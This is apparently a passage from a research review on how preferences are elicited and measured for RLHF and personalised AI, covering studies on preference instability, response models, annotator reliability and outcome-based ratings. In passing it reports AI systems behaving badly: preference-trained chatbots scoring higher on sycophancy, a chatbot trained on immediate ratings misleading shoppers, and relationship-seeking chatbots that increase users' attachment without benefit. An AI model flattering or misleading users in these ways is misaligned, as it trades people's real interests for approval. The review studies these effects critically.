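Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people can rank the same two options in opposite ways depending on how they are asked. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, they offered people pairs of bets. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning \$4 and a 1% chance of losing \$1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning \$16 and a 67% chance of losing \$2. The average payoffs were almost the same, \$3.95 for the safe bet and \$3.94 for the long shot.

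People first chose one bet from each pair, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173 people, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 people never made it. Random mistakes should produce reversals in both directions, so they can't easily explain this imbalance. The usual explanation is that the chance of winning counts for more when people choose than when they name a price, because they start the price from the prize, which is also in dollars, and don't lower it enough for the small chance of winning.

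Slovic later called this the construction of preference. He argued that people often have no complete ranking and build one from whatever the question draws their attention to. A preference-learning system trained on choices and one trained on prices could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same person, and each could do well on held-out answers of its own kind. Researchers would notice the conflict only if they tested each model on the other kind of answer.

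### The same kidney patients, again and again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how often people change their answers to moral questions. They asked people online which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, each profile listed the years of life the patient would gain, their elderly dependents, their time on the waiting list, their working hours after the transplant and their level of obesity. People could take part in ten sessions of 60 pairs over two weeks. The researchers repeated six pairs, switching the patients and reordering the features to make the pairs harder to recognise. They designed three of these pairs to be easy and three to be hard.

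The analysis covered 52 people. On the easy pairs, people picked the patient they usually chose at least 99% of the time. On the hard ones, they did so 86–88% of the time. That is less stable than it sounds, because the measure can't fall below 50%, and someone who tossed a coin for all 20 showings of a pair would average about 59%. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed an answer on any of the six pairs.

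Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people gave different answers to the same pair. A window asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one of the hard pairs. They changed their answers to a pair more often when a Bradley-Terry model of their preferences gave the two patients similar scores (a correlation of 0.43 on the hard pairs). Random error would produce this pattern under the response model, but so would indifference between the patients.

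To look for changes of mind, Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, compared with 73.4% for models of different people. When they simulated people who followed a fixed rule without error, the session models of each simulated person agreed on 88.6%. They take the lower agreement for real people as evidence that people changed how they decided from one session to the next.

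The evidence for this is weak, because slips alone would also make the session models differ. A better baseline would be a simulated person who has fixed preferences but slips as often as real people do. The comparison between people is also uneven, because its models learned from all of a person's sessions and so had more data and less noise than the single-session models. The gap between how much people agree with themselves and how much they agree with others may therefore be larger than these figures suggest. Participants saw each repeated pair twice per session, so the data could separate slips from changes of mind, but the stability score combines answers from within and between sessions.

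Boerstler and colleagues point out that the hard pairs are also the most informative about where a person's preference switches from one option to the other. An active learner may therefore choose the questions that people answer least reliably.

### When active learning loses its advantage

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, used simulations to test how much this matters. They compared random queries with two active methods, one that chose queries by information gain and one that chose the pair whose answer was most uncertain under the current model. All three methods used the same kind of linear model to predict answers. Each simulated person answered up to 50 queries. The researchers then tested the predictions on 1,000 held-out pairs and averaged the results over 50 simulated people.

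Both active methods beat random queries when the simulated people fit the methods' assumptions. The table shows how information gain performed when the simulated people broke one of its assumptions.

| How the simulated person behaved | Information gain compared with random queries |
|---|---|
| Slipped, mostly when the options were close | Better, even with a lot of noise |
| Switched to new weights, with 5 features | Usually recovered and did better again |
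| Switched after 20 or 30 queries, with 10 features | In many cases no better or worse, up to the last query |
| Had slightly different weights for every query | About the same at almost every noise level |
| Followed if-then rules, with few features | About the same or worse |
| Followed if-then rules, with many features | Slightly better after 30 queries |
| Used features missing from the model | Less of an advantage the more features were missing |

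The method that picked the pair whose answer was hardest to predict was less robust to mistaken answers, and its advantage disappeared when they were frequent. Unlike information gain, it doesn't account for whether the person would also find the pair hard to judge.

If a person's preferences change late in learning, the learner is already confident in the old weights. Like a robot that has formed a mistaken belief from demonstrations, it then asks few questions about what seems settled, even though that may be what has changed. Random queries continue to cover all the features, so they provide evidence of the change sooner. With more features, the learner has more weights to correct.

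A wrong model can also lead the learner to avoid the questions that would reveal the mistake. Suppose a robot considers only two kinds of user. For one, the reward rises by 3 as speed goes from 0 to 1, and for the other it falls by 3. At the start, comparing speed 0 with speed 1 gives 0.72 bits of information on average, while comparing speed 0.5 with speed 1 gives only 0.31 bits. The first comparison stays the most informative whatever the user answers, so the robot never shows a medium speed.

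Now suppose the user likes a medium speed best and finds both extremes about equally bad. If they happen to pick the fast movement twice in a row, the robot assigns a 99.8% probability to this user wanting the fastest possible movement, and nothing in its data contradicts this. Random queries would sometimes compare the medium speed with each extreme, and the user would choose the medium speed both times. No straight-line reward can explain those choices, so a researcher who checked the fit could see that the model was wrong. The robot would still need a better model to use the answers, which is why random queries don't solve the problem in the simulations either.

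Keswani and colleagues suggest giving older answers less weight and using models that allow features to interact. These remedies work best if the designer knows in advance what is likely to go wrong. A designer who doesn't know could mix some random queries in with the active ones, though this slows learning when the model is right. We can't tell from the simulations how often these measures are needed, since nobody has shown that real people switch to entirely new preferences halfway through 50 questions.

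### Judging a clip by its rewards or its decisions

A response model can also be wrong about what people judge. When the options are short clips of a longer task, researchers usually assume that people compare the total reward collected in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) doubt this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In their example, one clip ends with a fast car heading for a brick wall, and another shows the car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The scrape lowers the reward in its clip, while the coming crash happens after the other clip ends. The car about to crash therefore has the higher total, though most people would presumably prefer the escape.

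Their alternative is that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning the reward that its decisions gave up compared with the best possible ones. If chance plays no part in the task, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret}=V^*(\text{start})-\big(\text{total reward in the clip}+V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

where $V^*$ is the most reward that can still be collected from a given position. The model then puts regret into the Bradley-Terry formula, so that people tend to prefer the clip with less of it.

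Suppose every step has a reward of −1 and a robot starts five steps from its goal, so that $V^*(\text{start})=-5$. In clip A it takes two steps towards the goal, and in clip B it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the total-reward model predicts a 50/50 choice. The regret of A is $-5-(-2-3)=0$ and the regret of B is $-5-(-2-7)=4$, so the regret model predicts a 98% chance that a person chooses A. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), which examines what happens when an algorithm treats regret-based answers as if they were based on total reward, uses an example with the same totals.

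Knox and colleagues tested the total reward and regret models on 1,812 choices by 50 people who had learned to play a delivery game in which coins, roadblocks and sheep on the road had known dollar values. The log loss (in natural logarithms) was 0.62 for total reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means that the typical probability given to people's actual answers was 54% under total reward and 57% under regret. Regret was slightly better, but both models left most of the variation in the answers unexplained.

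The choice of model had more effect on behaviour. With small sets of answers, the regret model led to near-perfect play more often than the total-reward model. Both models always led to near-perfect play with large sets, but the total-reward model needed extra pairs that the researchers had collected specifically to help it. Without those pairs, it produced play that was worse than moving at random.

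This happens partly because, in the total-reward model, a constant added to every step's reward cancels out when two clips of the same length are compared. Answers from the five-step example would therefore fit a reward of +1 per step as well as a reward of -1 per step. But a robot that received +1 for every step would avoid the goal forever. The regret model predicts different answers for these two reward functions, because walking away from the goal is a mistake when each step gives -1 and a good decision when each step gives +1.

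The regret model has its own weakness, since it assumes that people can recognise a good decision. The two models also treat luck differently. The total-reward model predicts that people will prefer a clip where somebody buys a winning lottery ticket to one where nobody buys a ticket. The regret model predicts the reverse, because buying the ticket was a bad bet. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can answer either way, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

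### Training people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) followed up this suspicion in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They tried to get people to answer according to a chosen model, instead of looking for a model that fit their answers. They taught people the rewards in the delivery game, then pushed some towards judging clips by total reward and others towards judging them by regret. Control groups judged clips without this push.

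| Method | People per group | Shift towards total reward | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each clip's score | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training people to work out the score | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| The same training, followed by a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Small | Not significant |

The usual question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to think about total reward, the researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes". To encourage them to think about regret, they asked which one reflected "better decision-making". In a version of the game with random tunnels, they tried a question meant to make people consider both the reward in the clip and where the vehicle ended up. That question significantly shifted answers towards regret instead, so the effect of a new wording is hard to predict.

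The statistical tests treated 500 answers from ten people as independent, which overstates the evidence that the methods would work on other people. Training people to answer by regret did not carry over to a new game, possibly because they were tired, since that group reported more trouble focusing and following the method. Their answers also had less room to improve, because in the new game untrained people's answers already fit the regret model better than trained people's answers fit the total-reward model.

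Answers that fit the response model better usually led to a better reward function, but not always. Training people to use total reward made their answers fit the total-reward model, yet the learned reward function got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the model's inability to tell some reward functions apart. A response model can therefore describe people's answers well and still be a poor choice for learning from them. In their conclusion, they write that all the training led to better reward functions, but this contradicts their own summary of results.

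Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people express a preference without changing the preference itself. Their experiments can't test this, because all the participants worked with rewards that the researchers had taught them. When preferences are assigned this way, there is a correct answer under each preference model, and training can help people find it. When people use their own preferences, training could remove something they care about. For example, someone who learns to judge driving only by what happens within a clip may stop objecting when the car ends up too close to a wall.

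An experiment could separate these possibilities by training half of a group, then testing both halves on choices that matter to them, without telling them how to judge. If training removes noise, the model learned from the trained half should predict these choices better than one learned from the untrained half. If training replaces the preference, the model from the trained half should predict answers given under instruction well but these choices badly.

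### Answers with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply these doubts to language models. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model on the judgements of annotators who compare or rate its replies. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers have worked hard on combining these judgements without first checking whether they are preferences at all. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents seemed to answer without having an opinion.

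They sort annotators' answers into four types:

- non-attitudes, where the annotator has no preference
- constructed preferences, which depend on what the annotator happens to notice
- measurement artifacts, for example when the annotator misunderstood the task
- genuine preferences, which may still be unsettled.

To tell them apart, they propose repeating some items after a delay, rewording others, reversing the order of the options, and checking whether answers to related items are consistent. Repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items would add about 5–10% to the cost. None of these checks can detect annotators who are consistent but understand a word like "helpful" in different ways.

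Ghafouri and colleagues applied two of the checks to existing data. In PRISM, where people score chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale, one annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one annotator rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0. For three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

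These examples don't show how common non-attitudes are. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where someone's scores for an identical reply differed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 of them as non-attitudes, which is 57% of the inconsistent cases, not of all answers. They based the classification partly on whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the content, so one would expect all 18 cases involving greetings and the like to be classified as non-attitudes, as they were. The paper gives two figures for how often similar pairs in PRISM received inconsistent scores, 20% in one part and about 55% in another.

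Scores on a scale can also change when preferences don't. An annotator who scores every reply 20 points higher on Tuesday than on Monday will look inconsistent, but would pick the same reply from each pair on both days. Inconsistent scores are therefore only indirect evidence that the pairwise choices used in many RLHF systems are unreliable.

The paper also argues that inconsistency skews results in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average, and filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. But this analysis measured consistency by how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random sets of their ratings. Requests on the same theme can differ a lot in how harmful they are, so someone who carefully separates mild requests from serious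 ones would look inconsistent, while someone who rates everything about privacy as very harmful would look consistent. The annotators classed as more consistent may therefore have been stricter rather than more reliable.

The best reply to the paper's main argument is that unreliable answers can still be useful. If a person picks their favourite 60% of the time, one answer provides only 0.03 bits of information. But if the errors are independent, the majority of 25 such answers identifies the favourite about 85% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that someone who prefers A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn. They object that averaging can't recover a preference that doesn't exist or remove an error that always goes the same way, such as the effect of a particular wording. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting answers with their checks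 would produce better reward models.

Later choices can be used to test, case by case, whether answers reflect a preference. If they don't, they shouldn't predict a particular person's later choices any better than knowing what most people would choose. In the marketing experiment with cruises, answers with consequences predicted choices two weeks later much better than guessing, so at least some of those answers probably reflected something lasting. Nobody has shown the same for ratings of chatbot greetings. The later choices should also differ in wording and format from the original questions. Otherwise, a model that has learned only how people react to a certain phrase will pass the test by predicting their next reaction to it.

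## When what people choose differs from what helps them or what they endorse

A preference can last for years and still lead someone to choose badly. Suppose someone wants to learn enough Spanish to order dinner on a trip next month. An assistant offers two lesson plans, one with short games and one with tutor conversations. The person picks the games every time, although the conversations would teach them more of what they need. If they thought about it longer, they might decide to skip the lessons and spend the month with their children.

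"What the user wants" can therefore mean what they pick now, what serves their goal, or what they would approve of after reflection. Researchers have to choose one of these before they can say whether a method works (the problem of the criterion). Accuracy on held-out choices measures only what the user picks, so a model that correctly predicts they will pick the games gets a perfect score whether or not they can order dinner when they arrive.

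What serves the user's goal still depends on their wishes, because the user chooses the goal. But once the user has named it, whether an option serves it is a question of fact, which people can answer wrongly.

### Plans that people liked and plans that worked

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested how well people can tell which of two plans will help them more. A language model wrote two step-by-step plans for each of 300 questions, half maths and half trivia. On a website called Planorama, 126 people read both plans and said which would help them solve the question faster and more accurately. The website then gave them one plan at random. They followed it one step at a time, with a calculator or a web search, and had three minutes to answer. This produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts.

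The researchers measured success by whether the first answer was right and how many seconds it took. Nobody could try both plans for a question, because they would know the answer after the first. Simple averages could therefore favour a plan that happened to go to better solvers. To correct for this, Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, a method from exam design:

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(\theta-\beta)}}$$

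Here $\theta$ is the person's skill, $\beta$ is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and $\gamma$ sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them. Suppose $\gamma=1$ and half the people given a plan succeed. The difficulty is then 0 if they have average skill ($\theta=0$) and 1 if they are better than average ($\theta=1$). A similar formula covers the time taken for correct answers. Of the two plans for a question, the one with the lower difficulty counts as more helpful.

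Most people preferred the more helpful plan for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions, barely better than chance. GPT-4o did hardly better, at 59% and 56%. Six reward models, which developers use to score a language model's replies during training, picked the more helpful plan between 51% and 60% of the time.

These figures partly reflect noise in the measure of helpfulness. Each plan had only about seven attempts. If one plan led to a correct first answer 80% of the time and the other 60%, comparing their accuracy over seven attempts each would identify the better plan only about 79% of the time. Many pairs may also have contained two equally good plans. Balepur and colleagues found clear differences between the better- and worse-performing plans in each pair, but ranking plans by noisy results would produce a gap even if the plans were identical. At least some of the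 trivia pairs contained plans that differed in helpfulness, since the plan that worked better for a GPT-4o agent was also more helpful to people 63% of the time, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

Random assignment allows a simpler test without the difficulty estimates. People were about as fast and accurate with the plan they had preferred as with the one they had rejected. So the low agreement can't be explained by the majority vote hiding people's knowledge of which plan suits them. With over 4,000 attempts, a large benefit from getting one's preferred plan should have shown up.

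People seem to have judged the plans by their appearance. They favoured plans with fewer steps and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. Such features explained 12–14% of the variation in preferences but almost none of the variation in helpfulness. One maths problem gave a basketball player's total points over 15 games and asked how many three-pointers she averaged per game. Most people preferred the plan that subtracted her other points from the total and divided at the end. Only 30% of those who followed that plan got the answer right first time, while everyone who worked out the points per game first did. Both plans were correct, but the second was easier to carry out, which people could hardly have known before trying.

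In Planorama, people had to predict which plan would help them do better. When such a prediction is wrong, going by the results respects the person's goal more than going by their choice. It is less clear what to conclude when people choose for other reasons, such as enjoying one way of working more. The study used only questions with definite answers, so it can't show how often people misjudge advice about their careers or friendships.

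People can misjudge how much a tool helps them, even after using it. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), some participants had to analyse their task and make decisions about it while working with an AI. They performed better than the others but rated the AI as less helpful, perhaps because the extra steps took effort.

### Four chatbots, judged in several ways

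Most conversations with a chatbot have no correct answer to check replies against, so researchers usually ask people which replies they like. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same people's preferences in several ways. It drew its participants from PRISM, the 2023 study in which 1,500 people rated chatbots' replies. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to compare four models.

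The first was an ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The second was the same model after further training on the pooled preferences of all PRISM participants. The third had similar training but also learned a short numerical profile of each person from their own ratings. The fourth had no extra training and instead received a description of the person before the conversation. This description gave the person's demographic details, either alone or with a summary of their stated wishes and past conversations.

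Each person had four rounds of conversation, about anything they liked, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they sent the same opening message to all four models, picked the best reply, and then chatted with all four side by side for at least two minutes. The models had neutral labels and random positions on the screen.

At the end of each round, participants ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100 and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription, up to \$10. These bids were hypothetical, unlike the real purchases in market research. The researchers also recorded which model participants wrote to first after seeing the opening replies, and how much they wrote to each model.

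| Model | Picked after the first reply | Rating compared with ordinary model | Weekly bid compared with ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on pooled preferences, with individual profiles | 31.8% | +5.8 | +\$0.43 |
| Trained on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 | +\$0.33 |
| Ordinary | 22.0% | – | – |
| Given a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 | −\$0.22 |

Most of the improvement over the ordinary model came from the pooled data. Individual profiles added about 1.5 rating points, roughly a quarter of the total gain. This 1.5-point gain was statistically significant, but the difference in how often people ranked each model first was not. The differences in first picks and bids fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests.

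The gain could be small even if people's preferences differ widely, because PRISM had collected only about 46 ratings per person, which is little data for learning an individual's taste. The pooled model could also adapt to people indirectly, since what someone asks about reveals something about the replies they like. Changing tastes probably matter less, because 92% of participants, when shown the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023, agreed that it still reflected their preferences.

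### When the measures disagree

On average, the measures agreed on the favourite model 65% of the time. Ratings and bids agreed most often, at 72%. What people said matched what they did only 30–39% of the time, not far above the 25% expected by chance with four models. This doesn't show which measure is wrong. Someone may write first to the model with the strangest reply, or write at length to one that keeps misunderstanding them. But a system that learned from people's attention would often favour a different model from one that learned from their rankings.

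People also tended to pick longer replies. An extra 100 characters in the first reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being picked. The trained models wrote the longest first replies, averaging about 355 characters, and the models that read a description wrote the shortest, averaging about 262. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the model with individual profiles still beat the ordinary one, but much of the pooled model's advantage disappeared. The adjustment makes the comparison fairer if people merely take length as a sign of quality, but it removes part of the benefit if longer replies contain more useful information.

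Another language model scored the replies for several traits on a scale from 1 to 10. The models trained on preferences scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy (agreeing too readily and flattering people), 0.63 higher for acting like a friend, and 0.46 higher for specificity. People gave higher ratings to replies with more of each trait. Each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, and each extra point of specificity with a rating 4.88 points higher. If these links are causal, more specific answers raised the trained models' ratings by about 2.2 points and more sycophancy raised them by about 1.1.

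After the experiment, participants rated six ways of personalising a model on usefulness, comfort and how much control each gave them. Active methods, in which people state their preferences or judge replies, scored 74.2 out of 100 on average. Passive methods, which infer preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history, scored 52.5. Participants found personalisation based on chat history useful but felt it left them less in control. They were least willing to let a system use their physiological responses or psychological traits.

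This supports asking people about their preferences instead of inferring them silently, although participants who had returned to a study full of ratings may mind questions less than most users. People can also accept a method without liking its results. Participants found stating their preferences among the most acceptable methods, but they did not like a model prompted with those statements better than the ordinary one.

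### Asking again once people know the outcome

One way to distinguish good replies from pleasing ones is to ask people to rate them again once they know the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried this with 200 people who shopped with a chatbot's help. Each person had an assigned requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see which products met it. The study compared two chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings that took a simulated outcome of the purchase into account. Another language model supplied the training ratings.

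Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could then keep or return the product, which gave the researchers a regret rate. The researchers also scored each decision, giving 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. The score for a suitable product was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid \$400 when the cheapest suitable product was \$300 scored 0.75.

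| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The later ratings showed whether a chatbot had misled people, but the first ratings could not. The study made this easy because a single fact determined whether the purchase was good, and people learned that fact within minutes. The results of career advice may take years to appear and may depend on many things besides the advice.

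A second verdict also fails if people never find out they were wrong. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify conversations that users of the Claude chatbot had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users approved more often than average of conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or in which they handed over personal decisions. Approval was below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words against their own values, partly because the classifier often identified such cases by expressions of regret. But approval was above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they still held it.

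These comparisons can't show that users would have liked other replies less. Sharma and colleagues add that the high approval could reflect a lasting wish to let someone else decide. In that case, users might still approve of the conversation after reflecting on it.

### Does reflection uncover a preference or create one?

Reflection can change someone's verdict even when they learn no new facts, because it makes them consider things they had overlooked. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, made reflection part of how they elicited preferences. In their first study, 21 people taught a system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour. Participants watched an agent collect apples on a small grid where it and three other agents each owned an orchard, and explained whether each example was respectful.

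GPT-3.5 then guessed which features the person was judging by and suggested others to consider. If this changed the person's view, they could revisit the examples. Next, the system had them judge the example with the most uncertain classification. GPT-3.5 evaluated new behaviour by predicting the person's judgement from the whole conversation, so the conversation served as the reward function.

The second study used the same procedure with nine people and dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another. In both studies, participants labelled 50 more cases after the dialogue, and 20 of these served as the test. The comparison system chose its examples the same way and also asked for explanations, but had no reflective dialogue.

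| Accuracy on the test cases | Respectful behaviour | Driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| With reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Without reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network, 30 labels from the person | 59% | 79% |
| Small neural network, 30 labels from every participant | 48% | 77% |

The gain from reflection was clear in the first study ($p=0.002$) and borderline in the second ($p=0.05$). In the second, a simple network trained on the person's own labels did much better than either dialogue system. The network was given 26 ready-made features for each dilemma, but it needed less of people's time. The dialogue took over 18 minutes on average, while people labelled all 50 cases in about 12 minutes, so 30 labels would take about 7 minutes. For respectful behaviour, where people disagreed more and the relevant features were harder to list in advance, the dialogue was worth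 the extra time.

The timing of the test makes it hard to tell what effect the reflection had. Suppose someone first judges respect only by whether the agent stays in its own orchard. The system suggests that collecting rubbish might matter too, and they agree. If this changes their verdict on 5 of the 20 test cases, a model that had perfectly learned their original view would score 75%, and one that had perfectly learned the new view would score 100%. The reflective system would look 25 points better because it had learned a change in view that it had itself caused.

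In interviews, several participants said that the system's suggestions had made them revise their definition of respect, and 7 of the 21 had gone back over the examples during the dialogue. Others kept their original view. Blair and colleagues interpret the changes as reflection refining people's preferences, in line with research on constructed preferences, but the accuracy figures would be much the same if the system had persuaded people to adopt its own ideas.

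The previous section's test for whether questions shape a preference would help here. The system could suggest rubbish collection to one group and waiting one's turn to another, and researchers could check whether the groups end up defining respect differently. Both groups should also label some cases before the dialogue and again a few weeks later, without the system, to show whether any change lasts.

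Even a created preference can deserve respect. A person who had never thought about rubbish may be glad that somebody raised it, as they might be glad of a friend's advice. Whether this is manipulation depends partly on whether they would still hold the new view after hearing the case against it and learning where the suggestion came from. Reflection is therefore a demanding standard, and one friendly conversation that presents only one side can't meet it.

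### What people say they want

Researchers can also ask people for general principles. The 1,500 participants in PRISM were asked to describe in a few sentences how an AI should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of the answers, and every other value appeared in less than a quarter.

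People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted expert consensus or cited sources, others wanted all sides of an argument, and a few wanted unpopular views that they believed others were suppressing. People also disagreed on some subjects, such as whether an AI should seem human. Of the 15% who mentioned this, 57% were in favour, 33% were against and the rest had mixed views. Many wishes also had conditions, such as avoiding rude language unless the user asks for it. People can't express these conditions by choosing between two replies.

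These answers averaged only 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as what came to mind first. Sorting them also took judgement, and two people working independently agreed only moderately. Someone who didn't mention privacy may care about it a great deal or take it for granted. The researchers therefore suggest asking people about specific values and explaining the trade-offs, for example that making a model warmer can make it less accurate.

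They also checked 50 of the original conversations against reliable sources. Twelve replies made factual claims, nine of these contained an error, and in two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the users may not have noticed the errors, but the cases show how people can choose against a value they would endorse. If users reward a confident reply because they can't check it, a model trained on their choices will learn to sound right.

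Asking people for their reasons is not a safe substitute for observing their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting help with a piece of writing, but urgency had almost no correlation with when they chose help. The effort involved did correlate with their choices (0.60). A system built on the stated reasons would offer help at times that don't match people's choices. The study doesn't show whether following their stated reasons or their choices would have served them better.

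### The case for keeping choices as the standard

Relying on people's choices leaves the decision with the person it affects. Someone may pick the slower of two plans because they enjoy working that way, but a researcher who measures only speed and accuracy would record the choice as a mistake. Balepur and colleagues themselves warn that training only on what helps people could become paternalistic. A company that decides what is good for its users can also mistake its own interests for theirs. Sharma and colleagues argue that people have to discover their own values, and that an AI that substitutes its judgement for theirs risks disempowering them, even if the aim is to help them.

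Benefit is also hard to measure because there is usually more than one kind. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people got better results in a game while they had AI help, but when they later played without it, they did not do detectably better than people who had never had help. Which result matters more depends on whether a person wants to win now or learn the game, so researchers can't choose the right measure without asking.

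These are good reasons to let people choose, but weaker reasons to train a system on choices that people made before they could know the results. An assistant can respect a user's right to pick the Spanish games without assuming that the choice is well informed, and it can tell the user that the conversations work better.

How much weight a choice deserves depends on what the person could judge when they made it. If a robot's user prefers slower movements because fast ones make them nervous, that preference largely settles the matter. A choice between two plans, products or pieces of advice usually involves predicting the results, so the actual results should count for more. They should be judged against a goal the user has named, although people sometimes name a goal that sounds good but care about something else. If the traveller has tried both kinds of lesson, knows that the conversations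 teach more and still picks the games, the most likely explanation is that they mainly wanted to have fun.

This kind of informed second choice combines the standards without handing the decision to a researcher. It takes more effort to collect than an ordinary comparison, because people have to experience both options or at least learn how they turned out. Researchers could collect such choices for a small sample and use them to check whether people's first choices agree with them.

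### What each test would require

| Standard | What researchers need | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| What people pick now | Held-out choices, with the source of each option hidden | People judge by appearance or can't foresee the results |
| What serves their goal | A goal that each user names in advance, a measure of success, and random assignment of options | The measure leaves out something the user cares about |
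| What they approve of later | A second verdict after they learn the outcome | They never learn the truth, or they defend what they chose |
| What they approve of after reflection | Choices before and after, arguments on both sides, a group that doesn't reflect, and a later follow-up | The discussion pushes them in one direction |

Random assignment let the Planorama researchers tell whether a plan was good or had merely been chosen by good solvers. A test of elicitation methods could also use random assignment, giving half the participants the option ranked highest by a model of their choices and the other half the option ranked highest by a model trained on outcomes.

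Longer studies need a comparison group as well. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. How useful people found the chatbot and how close they felt to it changed over the five days whether or not it was personalised, mostly because of repeated use. Without the non-personalised group, the researchers could have mistaken these changes for effects of personalisation.

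Continued use is also an unreliable measure of benefit. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes trials with 3,534 people, some of whom talked to chatbots that tried to form a relationship with them. Over four weeks, people enjoyed these chatbots less but increasingly wanted to seek such company again, and the researchers found no benefit to their psychological or social health. A company that measured success by how many users came back would have counted this as an improvement.

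Measuring later verdicts also requires many participants. Suppose that a month later, 70% of people who used one method would make the same choice again, compared with 80% for another method. To detect this difference with the usual 80% power, a study needs about 290 people per group, or about 390 at the start if a quarter don't return for the follow-up. As with tiring questions, dropout can also bias the results, because people who regret their choice may be the least willing to come back.

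## Simulated users in place of people

Detecting a difference in people's later verdicts can take hundreds of participants and a month of waiting, while a program can answer thousands of queries in an afternoon. Researchers therefore often test elicitation methods on simulated users first, and sometimes only on them, as with CAPE and ALEC. In robotics, a simulated user is usually a random set of reward weights plus a formula that turns them into answers. In language model research, it is usually a language model told to play a particular person.

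### Random weights and a formula

To simulate a robot's user, a researcher draws a set of weights, say 3.2 for speed and 1.0 for clearance, and hides it from the learner. If the response model gives the answer "fast" a 0.90 chance, the program answers "fast" when a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.90. Averaging over hundreds of simulated users removes most of the sampling noise that affects a study with 12 people.

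These simulations often use the same response model for the user and the learner. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), each simulated user has three weights, and each weight takes one of five values from −1 to 1, which gives 125 possible users. They all answer according to the same Bradley-Terry formula that the learner uses.

Simulated users are a good test of the algorithm, because if a learner can't recover their weights, the fault must lie in the algorithm or its code. But they leave out most of what goes wrong with people. There is no misspecification, because a simulated user's reward depends only on the listed features and its mistakes follow the learner's model exactly. There is also no fatigue, so the fortieth answer is as careful as the first. A question's difficulty depends only on how close the two rewards are, because the program reads the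 features directly, whereas a person may have to judge them from a confusing video of a robot arm. This probably explains why one of CRED's baselines performed about as well as CRED in simulation but not with people.

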